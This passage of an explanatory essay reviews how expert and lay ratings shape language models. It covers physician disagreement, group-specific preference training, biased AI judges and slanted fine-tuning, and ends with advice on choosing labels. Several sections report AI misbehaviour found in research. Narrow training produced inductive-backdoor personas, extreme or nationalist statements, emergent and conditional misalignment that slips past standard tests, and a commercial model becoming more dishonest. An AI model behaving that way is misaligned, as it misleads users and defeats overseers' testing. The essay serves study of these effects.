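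The two researchers analysed 60,896 of the judgements, by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians had judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Much of their agreement could be chance, because 77% of the judgements were "met", and two people answering at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Correcting for chance agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.36.

Differences in physicians' overall leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements. This is weak evidence against professional outlook as a cause, because the figure doesn't capture strictness on particular criteria, and C was strict mainly about boundaries and empathy. The criterion explained another 15.8%. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician a separate standard for each criterion, about half of that share shifted to the personal standards. Consistent differences of outlook may therefore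 account for about 8% of the variation, far less than the 81.8% that neither the physician nor the criterion explained.

Missing information made disagreement more likely. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the user's question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases in which medicine had no clear answer. In the interview with Jafari's team, Psychiatrist B suggested a likely reason, which is that each rater imagines a different person when a message contains little information about its writer. These differences explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would remain even if context were added.

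OpenAI later built a test from clinicians' own use of ChatGPT and had physicians resolve their differences in advance. *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least three physicians wrote and adjudicated each scoring rubric over three phases. The best system, GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, scored higher than physicians who had unlimited time and web access. The scores measure how closely an answer matches what the adjudicators agreed on, so a doctor with a defensible minority view could lose marks.

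### ChatGPT in sensitive conversations

More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI change how ChatGPT responds to signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking and emotional reliance on AI, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). They wrote ideal replies, rated the safety of real ones and advised on the company's approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to ideal and undesired behaviour, asked outside experts to review its definitions, and used the guides to train and score the model. Psychiatrists and psychologists then reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found that the new GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies than the older GPT-4o.

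The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, a level OpenAI calls fair. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what share of replies the clinicians approved. If they approved half, the figures correspond to kappas of 0.42 to 0.54. If they approved 80%, chance alone would produce 68% agreement, and the kappas would be only 0.09 to 0.28.

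According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, physicians have now reviewed more than 700,000 example replies, and their feedback becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria. Whoever writes a rubric must still choose between standards like A's and C's, however many replies the physicians review.

OpenAI did not explain in its 2025 announcement how it settled disagreements among clinicians. One of its examples of an improved reply would probably have divided Jafari's psychiatrists. In it, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT answers that no outside force can do that, offers calming exercises, suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend, and gives a crisis number. It never mentions that it is an AI. On boundaries, A would probably have found the reply acceptable, and C would probably have given it a 2.

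## Language models trained on ratings from different social groups

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from members of the public in different social groups, trained language models on each group's ratings and compared the models' replies. This went further than Jafari's study of psychiatrists.

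### How the groups rated the same material

The team recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants rated 1,761 prompt-reply pairs on topics related to gender. Some prompts were hostile, such as one asking why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". The replies came from a model with no safety filtering. The team sometimes told the model to answer as an empathetic person, a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy, so that the replies would reflect different values.

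Each participant rated five pairs. They indicated how far they agreed that a reply was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotyped or helpful on a five-point scale. Emotional awareness meant correctly identifying and considering the user's emotions. About three participants rated each reply, and their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases.

Men rated the replies as less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than White participants did. Ali and colleagues put these differences at 18%, 27% and 44%, but these are differences in odds, not in average ratings. If a woman has a 50% chance (odds of 1 to 1) of agreeing that a borderline reply is toxic, a man's odds are 18% lower, or 0.82 to 1, which is a 45% chance. If a liberal has a 50% chance of agreeing that a reply is emotionally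 aware, a conservative has a 56% chance. If a White participant has a 50% chance, a Black participant has a 59% chance.

### Differences between the trained models

The team then used DPO, a form of preference training, to train seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored each of the trained models' replies for toxicity, on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as either 0 or 1.

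| Groups compared | Quality | Raters' odds of a higher rating | Average score of the trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with women | Toxicity | 18% lower | 0.035 higher |
| Conservatives with liberals | Emotional awareness | 27% higher | 0.049 lower |
| Black with White raters | Emotional awareness | 44% higher | 0.046 lower |

These effects are small. A difference of 0.049 means GPT-4o-mini classified about five more replies in every hundred as emotionally aware when liberals had supplied the ratings. The toxicity gap between the men's and women's models is 3.5% of the scale, while training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times as much. But training on everyone's ratings raised emotional awareness by only 0.083, so the 0.049 gap is large relative to that increase.

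Such effects can also be small because the replies being rated are too alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study of 15,000 people in five countries, found that human preferences vary much more than the replies of 21 leading models. Raters can't teach a model how their values differ if they can only choose between similar replies. Ali and colleagues' instructions to answer as different kinds of people should have reduced this problem.

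The differences were statistically significant and consistent across the seven models. However, all seven learned from the same ratings, so if one group's sample happened to include unusual people or replies, every model would have been affected. This risk is greatest in the comparison of Black and White raters, because only 138 participants were Black, which limited each group's training set to at most 690 ratings. Participants rated replies drawn at random from the 1,761, so the two sets probably shared fewer than half of their replies. Training models on two random samples from the same group would show how large a gap can arise by chance.

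In all three comparisons, the models trained on the more lenient group's ratings scored worse. Men saw less toxicity in the replies, and the models trained on their ratings were more toxic. Conservatives and Black raters saw more emotional awareness, and the models trained on their ratings showed less of it. Leniency alone shouldn't have this effect, because DPO uses only which replies a rater prefers. But a lenient rater may give many replies the same top mark, much as Psychiatrist C gave most replies a 2 for boundaries, which leaves the model with less to learn from. The groups may also have preferred different kinds of reply, and the results don't show which explanation is right.

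### Who decides what is emotionally aware?

Suppose a woman writes that her colleagues keep talking over her in meetings. One group of raters prefers a reply that says being ignored must be frustrating, because it names her feeling. Another group prefers a reply that tells her that her ideas are worth hearing and suggests a way to finish her point, because it builds her confidence.

Suppose a model trained on the first group's ratings names the feeling in 60 of 100 replies and encourages the user in the other 40, while a model trained on the second group's ratings splits them 55 to 45. A judge who looks for named feelings scores the models 0.60 and 0.55, and one who looks for encouragement scores them 0.40 and 0.45. Either way, the gap is as large as the one Ali and colleagues found, but the judge determines which model scores higher. Their result therefore means that some models came closer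 to what GPT-4o-mini scores as emotional awareness, not necessarily that users would feel better understood.

To check the judge, two human experts assessed 50 replies, and they agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time on average. The 15% disagreement is three times the five-point gap between the models, which matters if the judge consistently favors one style of reply.

Language models used as judges can also give ratings closer to some social groups' than to others'. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared how 23 open models and human annotators rated texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. The models' ratings were generally closest to those of White and college-educated annotators, and about equally close to men's and women's. If GPT-4o-mini's ratings follow the same pattern, it could score the models trained on White people's ratings higher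 even where Black users would prefer the others. The study did not test GPT-4o-mini or ratings of emotional awareness.

Results from other research are more mixed. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found that models' views of what is legally reasonable were closer to those of White, older, male and more educated people. But in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025), the model, the prompt and the difficulty of the item predicted agreement with annotators far better than the annotators' demographics did. Its models agreed more with White annotators about offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-White annotators in one of the toxicity datasets.

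An AI judge can also reverse the preference of human readers. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by two DeepSeek models. Human readers preferred the reasoning model's story an estimated 42.9% of the time, while the AI judge preferred it almost every time.

Telling the judge to answer as a member of a particular group doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Occhipinti and colleagues told chat-trained models to judge as a Black annotator, the models' ratings moved, on average, further from those of Black annotators. Black annotators rated the offensiveness of texts 0.052 above the overall human average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.080.

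It is more convincing to ask people from the group to judge the models' replies. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a dataset for training models towards the values of particular countries. Human evaluators found the trained models' replies more representative of their national values. Ali and colleagues could similarly have asked new liberal, conservative, Black and White raters to compare the seven models' replies.

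### Training on one quality and testing another

Models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness from models trained on men's. Neither comparison of models trained on different groups' emotional awareness ratings showed a significant difference in toxicity.

Training on one quality also changed the other. Training on all participants' toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as the 0.083 from training on emotional-awareness ratings. Training only on emotional-awareness ratings lowered toxicity by about 0.146. A reply that doesn't insult the user will often seem more considerate, but the two qualities aren't simply opposites, since participants also rated as toxic 20.8% of the replies they considered emotionally aware.

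Training on the ratings affected more than the quality people were asked about, but these wider effects were similar across the groups compared. Even the direct differences between groups were below 0.05, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller indirect ones.

### Keeping disagreement or keeping more data

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of turning several people's toxicity ratings into training data. They did not report how many examples each method left, but their descriptions of the methods imply upper limits on those numbers.

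| Method | Ratings left, at most | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each reply | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Keep one person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous replies | About 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting and about six times as much as requiring full consensus. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But the training sets differed in size, and training on more examples usually moves a model further from where it started. These models started with little or no safety training.

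Keeping one person's rating gives a rough idea of how much the size of the dataset matters, because it preserves minority opinions in about the same proportion as the full set but with only a third as many ratings. It reduced toxicity by 0.096 less than the full set did. Majority voting fell short of the full set by only 0.084, so having less data could account for its whole disadvantage.

Averaging leaves no more ratings than majority voting, yet it almost matched the full set, so size can't explain everything. Suppose three people rate a reply's toxicity as 2, 4 and 5. No rating has a majority, and the team broke ties at random, so the label could be any of the three. The average is 3.67, which rounds to 4. With about three raters and five possible ratings, such ties must have been common, which may be why majority voting did little better than keeping one person's rating.

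Averaging gives each reply a single label, so the model can't learn that raters disagreed about it. Yet averaging worked about as well as keeping every rating, which also weakens the case that the improvement came from preserving disagreement. The experiment supports using everyone's ratings, for instance by averaging them. It doesn't show that the model kept minority views, because a toxicity score doesn't measure whose views a reply reflects.

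The comparison of rating scales has a similar weakness. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point ratings and by 0.198 when they were converted to yes or no. But the conversion dropped every neutral rating as well as removing shades of opinion.

### Why a group label is a poor guide

People in the same group often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each of the six groups, which is low by the usual standards.

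The difference between men and women is small by comparison. In the earlier example, a woman had a 50% chance of calling a borderline reply toxic and a man had a 45% chance. If a randomly chosen woman and man judge that reply independently, there is a 27.5% chance that only the woman calls it toxic and a 22.5% chance that only the man does. Guessing that the woman is stricter would therefore be wrong 45% of the time when they disagree.

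For this reason, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, recommends using demographic labels to define and audit a reference population without assuming that a group has one viewpoint. For example, a developer could use these labels to check whether a chatbot works worse for conservatives. But training a "conservative chatbot" on the average conservative's ratings would misrepresent many conservatives.

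Some of the disagreement may come from unformed opinions rather than different values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without having a real opinion, or form one on the spot from the wording of the question. When the team removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. But removing annotators can also remove real values, as with the Glasgow filter that favoured doctors whose grades were easy to learn.

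### Experts' preferences and the public's

The participants in Ali and colleagues' experiment were lay people, so we can't tell from it whether a chatbot trained on psychiatrists' ratings would differ from one trained on the public's. Several recent studies have compared what the two kinds of rater prefer.

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had communication experts, crowd workers and language models assess 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The crowd workers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of 21 measures. In one conversation, the supporter said that "we all wish things were different." The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone has. One of four crowd workers agreed. The other three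 saw it as validating the person's emotions, encouraging them to say more or showing understanding.

The language models' ratings agreed with the experts' about as well as the experts' agreed with each other's (median kappa 0.60 and 0.58). Between the crowd and the experts, kappa was only 0.33. An AI judge's standard of empathy may therefore be closer to an expert's than to the public's, which could help explain why models trained on ratings from Ali and colleagues' more generous raters scored lower.

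But the experts may have been wrong about what helps people. The people seeking support had rated the replies themselves on nine measures, and on six of these the crowd's ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were (a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11). Kumar and colleagues caution that both groups may have rated too generously out of politeness. Still, a chatbot trained to satisfy experts could learn a style of empathy that its users don't recognise.

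AI judges also seem less dependable than clinicians on safety. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), the AI judge agreed with the majority of clinicians about which reply was safer 71.6% of the time, while individual clinicians agreed with the majority of their colleagues 80.0%.

Literary experts and ordinary readers can have opposite preferences. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared 28 readers trained in creative writing with 516 college-educated general readers. When the AI worked only from a prompt with examples, the trained readers preferred human writing for its quality, with odds of about eight to one. General readers favoured the AI's writing, choosing it in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model.

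In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), fine-tuning models on particular authors' books shrank the gap between experts' and lay readers' preferences on writing quality from 38.7 to 6.7 percentage points. Most of the change was in the experts' preferences, possibly because fine-tuning had removed the clichés and ornate phrasing they disliked. If so, a model trained on experts' ratings would learn to avoid those faults, while one trained on lay readers' ratings might learn to produce them.

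In medicine, experts and patients often judge different things. *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) reports that experts gave physicians' written answers a perfect 5 for accuracy, style and precision, while patients gave them 2.5 for trust, 2.1 for comprehension and 2.3 for emotional tone. The experts' scores did not vary, which suggests that the experts treated the physicians' answers as the standard.

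Lay ratings may also miss medical errors. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated chatbots' answers to health questions. The lay people rated all the chatbots favourably and about equally. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered those answers more accurate and complete. Training such a model only on how easy its answers are to understand could therefore make it less accurate, but ten lay people, mostly young Europeans, are too few to be sure.

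None of these comparisons trained otherwise identical models on experts' and lay people's preferences, so how much a chatbot would inherit from either remains unmeasured. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that existing reward models often outperform non-expert raters, so only the best annotations can improve them further. That is a good reason to hire physicians to check medical facts, but it is less persuasive for questions of tone, which may have no correct answer.

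*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the developer's judgement, providing evidence about something, or having the authority to decide. A psychiatrist's training makes their rating good evidence of whether a reply is clinically safe, but it doesn't obviously give them the authority to decide how warm a chatbot should be with everyone else.

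## Old bird names and slanted economics answers

In Ali and colleagues' experiment, differences between groups' ratings of one quality did not measurably spread to another quality. But other researchers have shifted a language model's answers on many subjects by training it on a few hundred examples about a single subject. If expert labels can have the same effect, a developer who tests a model only on the subject of its labels could miss much of what it inherited from them.

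### The bird name experiment

Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 short exchanges. In each, a user asks for a bird species and the answer is a nineteenth-century name no longer in use. The names came from John James Audubon's *The Birds of America*, published between 1827 and 1838.

The trained model then answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were the nineteenth century. It listed the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of US states as 38. The country had 38 states from 1876 to 1889, but only 24 to 26 while Audubon's book was being published. The model had therefore learned a rough idea of the nineteenth century rather than the date of its source. Betley and colleagues call this a persona, but add that it need not be a single coherent character.

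A control model trained on modern bird names also gave some nineteenth-century answers, and the researchers did not explain why. Old names can't have caused those answers, so the effect of the old names is the difference between the two models' answers.

Betley and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on open models, so the effect isn't limited to GPT-4.1. They also found a similar effect with the former German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reproduced that result on Qwen3-14B. The model's training examples only matched numbers with city names such as "Danzig", but it began to produce German nationalist statements unprompted.

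GPT-4.1 presumably needed only 208 names because it had already learned from a lot of old writing, whereas TypewriterLM had to learn about the past from scratch.

### Why a whole persona may be easier to learn

A model can fit the 208 answers in at least two ways. It can adopt a nineteenth-century persona in general, or only when someone asks about birds. Betley and colleagues suggest that training favours the simpler of the two, and they put the idea in Bayesian terms:

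P(H | D) ∝ P(H) × P(D | H)

D is the training data and H is a way of behaving. P(D | H) is the probability of the data if the model behaves that way. P(H) is how plausible the behaviour is before considering the data, and it is lower for more complicated behaviours.

Suppose a modern assistant would give an outdated bird name 1% of the time, while the general persona and the bird-only rule would each do so 50% of the time. Each example then favours both alternatives over the modern assistant by 50 to 1, so after 208 examples the modern assistant is almost ruled out. But the persona and the rule predict the examples equally well, so the examples don't help to choose between them. If the persona started out 1,000 times as plausible as the rule, it would stay that way however many bird names the researchers added.

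The persona could start with such an advantage because GPT-4.1 learned from many texts in the voices of nineteenth-century people, real and fictional, but presumably from none by someone who writes like a Victorian only when naming birds. The training was also light, so it probably left most of what the model had learned intact.

### What would count against this explanation

Betley and colleagues call their explanation post hoc and don't claim it can predict the effect of training on another dataset. They propose testing it by measuring how much each behaviour changes the model's weights, but did not report running the test. Turner and colleagues made this measurement in 2025 for models trained on harmful medical advice, and found that confining the bad behaviour to medicine required a larger change than letting it spread. If a bird-only rule required a smaller change than the general persona,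 that would count against the explanation.

Another test would be to mix in modern answers to questions about technology. Suppose the general persona is only a tenth as likely as the bird-only rule to produce each of these answers. Three of them would cancel the persona's 1,000-to-1 advantage, and six would put the bird-only rule ahead by the same margin. Real training wouldn't follow these numbers exactly, but if the model kept the persona after training on many modern answers, simplicity would be a poor explanation.

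The explanation also implies that what a model learned earlier affects how far the effects of later training spread. Most of the evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow and harmful, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified patterns of activity inside models that correspond to undesirable personas, and showed that adjusting these patterns could strengthen or weaken the bad behaviour. This supports the idea that narrow training can bring out a persona, but not the claim that it does so because a persona is simpler.

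Direct tests of the effect of earlier training have given mixed results. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the amount of unwanted behaviour in a model's pretraining data. More exposure made the effects of later narrow training spread further when the task was hard, but made little difference when it was easy. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), the same insecure-code training made some saved versions of a model more misaligned and others slightly safer, depending on when in pretraining they were saved. Earlier training evidently matters, but a simple preference for familiar personas doesn't obviously predict such reversals.

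### Two hundred economics questions

Unlike bird names, experts' answers often contain opinions. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested whether a slant on one subject spreads to others. They had a Claude model answer 200 technical economics questions in three ways: left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced. On what to tax, for example, the right-leaning answer stresses how taxes on capital damage investment, and the left-leaning one stresses how much capital the rich own. All the answers are in dry academic prose, and the instructions ruled out parties, politicians and culture-war topics.

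The team trained a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set and asked it about ten other subjects, including criminal justice, health and history before 1900. A separate GPT-4.1 judge scored every reply from 0 (right) to 1 (left). Graham and colleagues call the range of subjects that shift "breadth", where the shift for a question is:

shift = average score after training − average score before

They also rewrote the economics answers in a chatbot's friendlier tone, keeping the arguments, and made a third version from 62 practical questions about business and finance.

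| Training answers | Right-leaning | Balanced | Left-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic tone | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| Assistant tone | −0.13 | −0.02 | +0.16 |
| Practical business questions | −0.13 | −0.01 | +0.15 |

The slanted sets moved the average score on all ten subjects in the expected direction. Replies about hobbies and games barely changed. Judges from three other model families gave nearly the same pattern but differed on the size of the shifts.

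The second measure, "amplification", is how much farther a model moves when trained on examples than when shown them in a prompt. The team put five of the training answers in the untrained model's prompt. By the paper's figures, left-leaning examples moved it about 0.15 to the left, most of the way to the trained model's 0.20. Right-leaning examples moved it by only about 0.01. Graham and colleagues recommend such prompts as an easy way to preview what training will do, but here they would have shown almost none of the rightward shift.

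### The effect of balanced answers

The balanced answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right, mostly towards the middle, because it started slightly left of centre at 0.58. Subtracting their effect leaves shifts of 0.15 for the right-leaning academic answers and 0.25 for the left-leaning ones.

This adjustment matters more in the team's other tests. On Google's Gemma 3, a smaller open model, the right-leaning answers produced a shift of −0.04 and the balanced ones −0.06. The left-leaning answers produced a shift of +0.09, so the slant still made a difference, but nothing suggests that the right-leaning answers made Gemma more conservative than the balanced ones did.

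The Political Compass Test, a questionnaire written by people, gave a similar result. On its economic scale, where −10 is furthest left and 10 furthest right, GPT-4.1 began at −8.4. It moved to −10 after the left-leaning answers, −3.5 after the balanced ones and −4.0 after the right-leaning ones, so even the "right-wing" model was still well to the left on this test.

Some of the trained models also expressed extreme views. When asked simply what it thought about Black people, the right-leaning model attributed remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences rather than discrimination. On 85 prompts designed to draw out extreme right-wing views, its average extremity score rose from 0.14 to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. But training on balanced economics also raised the score, to 0.29, which is more than half as large an increase. Some of the extreme replies may come from training on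 academic prose, which could make a model more likely to engage with questions it would otherwise deflect.

In some tests, training on musical taste shifted the model's politics more than training on economics did. The team trained GPT-4.1 on 100 short answers that favoured country music over hip-hop and didn't mention politics. On the Wahl-O-Mat, a German tool that matches voters with parties, the original model and the model trained on right-leaning academic economics were both closest to the Greens. The country music model was closest to the AfD, the party furthest to the right. This fits the persona explanation, since liking country music may reveal more about who is speaking than a view on the optimal tax base does.

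### Tone and ordinary business data

Graham and colleagues conclude that an assistant's tone weakens the effect, as the judge's scores in the table suggest. But their other tests of the right-leaning models suggest the opposite. When the models had to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of 159 questions, the original model chose the left-leaning one 70% of the time, the academic model 42% and the assistant model 33%. The assistant model also moved further right on the Political Compass Test, to +1.4. A friendlier tone may make the slant harder to notice in a written reply without making it weaker.

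The team also wrote 50 answers to workplace questions as a human-resources consultant concerned with diversity might. In one answer, the consultant is told that women leave the company at higher rates, calls this a systemic issue and recommends a pay audit. Training on these answers shifted the model's responses on other subjects to the left about 90% as far as training on the left-leaning economics answers did.

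However, the judge's instructions list systemic explanations as a sign of left-wing views. A model that had learned to look for systemic causes would therefore score further left on crime or health even if it had acquired no wider political identity. A company using the model might not want either kind of change.

Training on accurate content could still make the model worse at challenging dangerous ideas. Another 50 examples promoted food supplements using only claims backed by research, though the writer had chosen which findings to stress. The team then tested the trained model on messages from imaginary users with dangerous delusions or plans, such as giving up chemotherapy, and its score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.59. Training on accurate food-safety advice in the voice of a wellness magazine lowered the score to 0.58, while similar advice, also accurate, in a scientist's voice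 raised it to 0.82.

These results have several limits. Graham and colleagues chose the subjects by hand, so they could have missed shifts in other subjects. They trained one GPT-4.1 model on each dataset, so their margins of error cover variation between questions but not between training runs. They tested only two kinds of slant, political and scientific, and no models that reason before answering. They also say on their workshop poster that they don't really know what causes the effect.

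### When narrow training spreads

Training seems most likely to change a model's answers to questions that the original model already represented as similar to the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured this similarity inside models before training them on harmful examples. After training, questions further from those examples tended to get less malicious replies, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness across 12 settings.

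The strength of the change also matters, and so does the trait. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that, across five models, how often a persona appeared within the training subject helped predict how often it appeared outside that subject. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that excessive agreement and confident fabrication spread to new subjects more strongly than malice did.

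Larger models may be more susceptible. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which compared 12 models, those with over 200 billion parameters consistently became misaligned after narrow training, while those with under 70 billion did not. Earlier fine-tuning can also matter. What a model learns under a particular opening instruction can stay tied to that instruction, but *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that it spread more widely in models whose earlier fine-tuning had already changed their default persona.

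Reading the data is a poor way to predict these effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find 6,575 small datasets that each produce one of eight unrelated behaviours, including a nineteenth-century persona. A typical dataset has about 150 examples, and many of the datasets look like ordinary training data. The search used one small model, but 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models the team tried, rising to 85% for the nineteenth-century persona.

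In a test with 64 of these datasets, 21 machine-learning researchers tried to guess a behaviour that each dataset would cause. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A frontier language model scored 86%.

These datasets aren't a fair sample of training data, because the search kept the ones that worked. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the team trained a model on the same data again. But Ye and colleagues also cite a business-skills dataset that made a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7, more dishonest when used to train it. Anthropic discovered this only after releasing the model.

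### Mixing in other data

Developers rarely train a model only on 200 slanted answers, so Graham and colleagues repeated the economics experiment with 200 ordinary assistant answers mixed in, mostly about programming and everyday tasks. The leftward shift halved to 0.10 but remained significant on all ten subjects. The rightward shift fell almost to zero, at 0.02, and remained significant on only two.

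The added answers contained no politics, so they did little to contradict a political persona. By Betley and colleagues' reasoning, adding balanced answers to political questions should better confine the slant to economics, but Graham's team did not try this.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for signs of narrow training in models' activations rather than in their opinions. Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents greatly reduced these signs, but one small model also learned the intended facts less well.

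Mixing in other training data can also help when a model learns from labels. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) describes a classifier that learned to recognise cyberattacks but also wrongly flagged misinformation. Adding general instruction data largely corrected this.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026), however, found that models trained on a mixture of harmful and harmless data could pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the harmful examples. A developer who mixes in other data should therefore also test the model with unrelated questions written in the style of the expert material.

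### How closely this resembles expert curation

The economics answers are more uniform than most expert material. One model wrote all 200 from an explicit description of a viewpoint, so they share the same slant. The three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies disagreed about what made a reply good, so a model trained on all their ratings would get much less consistent evidence of a single outlook.

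Some real collections are nearly as uniform, though. Westlaw's editors follow one set of guidelines, and OpenAI's clinicians helped apply one company's definition of a desirable reply. A consistent house style could suggest a persona even if no individual expert holds strong views. It would probably have less influence in a large, varied training set, since Minder and colleagues found few or no traces of narrow training in models trained on broad collections of conversations.

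In the closest test so far, Graham and colleagues used text that people had written for other purposes. They took 147 questions and answers from the websites of three right-leaning American think tanks and 92 from two left-leaning ones. Training on the right-leaning texts shifted GPT-4.1 by −0.07, and training on the left-leaning ones shifted it by +0.11. These shifts were between a third and just over half as large as those from the artificial economics answers. On prompts designed to draw out extreme views, the share of highly extreme replies rose from 0.4% to 24.7% with the right-leaning texts and to 5.1% with the left-leaning ones. The effect therefore doesn't depend on machine-written data. But think tanks exist partly to persuade, and the left-leaning texts covered guns and immigration as well as wages, so the model had already trained on some of the topics in the test.

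The persona explanation also applies only to models that have already learned how different kinds of people talk. It doesn't apply to the random forests trained on Glasgow consultants' grades, which dealt only with six measurements. A language model trained on the same grades might connect a cautious doctor's habits with caution about money or travel, but nobody has tested this with real clinicians' labels. Researchers could do so by training two copies of a model, each on the ratings of a different psychiatrist, such as A and C, then asking both copies about subjects unrelated to mental health.

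## How to choose and use expert labels

A developer who wants expert judgement in a model must decide which experts to ask, what to ask them and how to combine their answers. Experiments support some of the steps below, while others are only advice.

| Step | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide what the label means | A few meetings | Tested: the choice changes what models learn |
| 2. Recruit from differing schools of thought | Higher fees, lower agreement | Advised |
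| 3. Write and pilot instructions | Several days of experts' time | Partly tested |
| 4. Have several experts label some of the same items | Fewer different items | Tested |
| 5. Repeat some items | About a tenth of the labels | Tested for finding inconsistency, not for improving models |
| 6. Test on experts absent from training | Computing time | Tested, mainly with crowd workers |
| 7. Separate errors from principled differences | More of the experts' time | Mostly advised |
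| 8. Combine the labels | Depends on the method | Tested, with mixed results |
| 9. Swap the label source and compare models | Extra training runs | Tested |
| 10. Ask the model about unrelated topics | A few hundred questions | Tested with slanted text, not expert labels |
| 11. Keep records and get licences | Administration and fees | Advised, and partly a legal duty |

### Decide what the label means

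A label can record a fact, a judgement under a rule, a forecast or an outcome. A hospital that wants a model to warn staff about patients like Mrs Smith could ask any of four questions.

| Kind of label | Question | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Was her temperature below 95°F? | The thermometer reading |
| Judgement under a rule | Does hospital policy call for warming her? | Clinicians with the policy in front of them |
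| Forecast | Will she get worse in the next 12 hours? | Clinicians who see only what staff knew at the time |
| Outcome | Did she get worse? | Her later record |

Using one kind of label as if it were another causes problems. For instance, models trained on factual answers flagged more violations of a rule than people who had read it.

If a model is meant to predict something that staff can later observe, the outcome is usually a better label than an expert's forecast. The main exception is when treatment changes the outcome. If nurses warm Mrs Smith and she recovers, her record looks like that of a patient who was never in danger, and a model trained on many such records could recommend against warming the next patient. Outcomes can also reflect unequal access to care, as health costs did. Developers can check for both problems by asking clinicians to forecast outcomes for a sample of patients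 and examining the cases where forecast and outcome differ.

Lay people are better than experts at judging their own experience, such as whether a reply is clear or makes them feel understood, but they are poor substitutes for physicians at spotting medical errors.

Unlabelled text suits a developer who wants breadth, or who worries that questions written by experts will be too narrow. A legal search engine might learn more about real problems from clients' letters than from questions based on headnotes, though the developer still has to choose which letters to include.

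Experts are most useful when a fact takes training to see or a rule takes professional knowledge to apply. Deciding which labels need an expert takes little effort, but someone with the authority to decide should do it, because otherwise each annotator will decide separately.

### Recruit and instruct the experts

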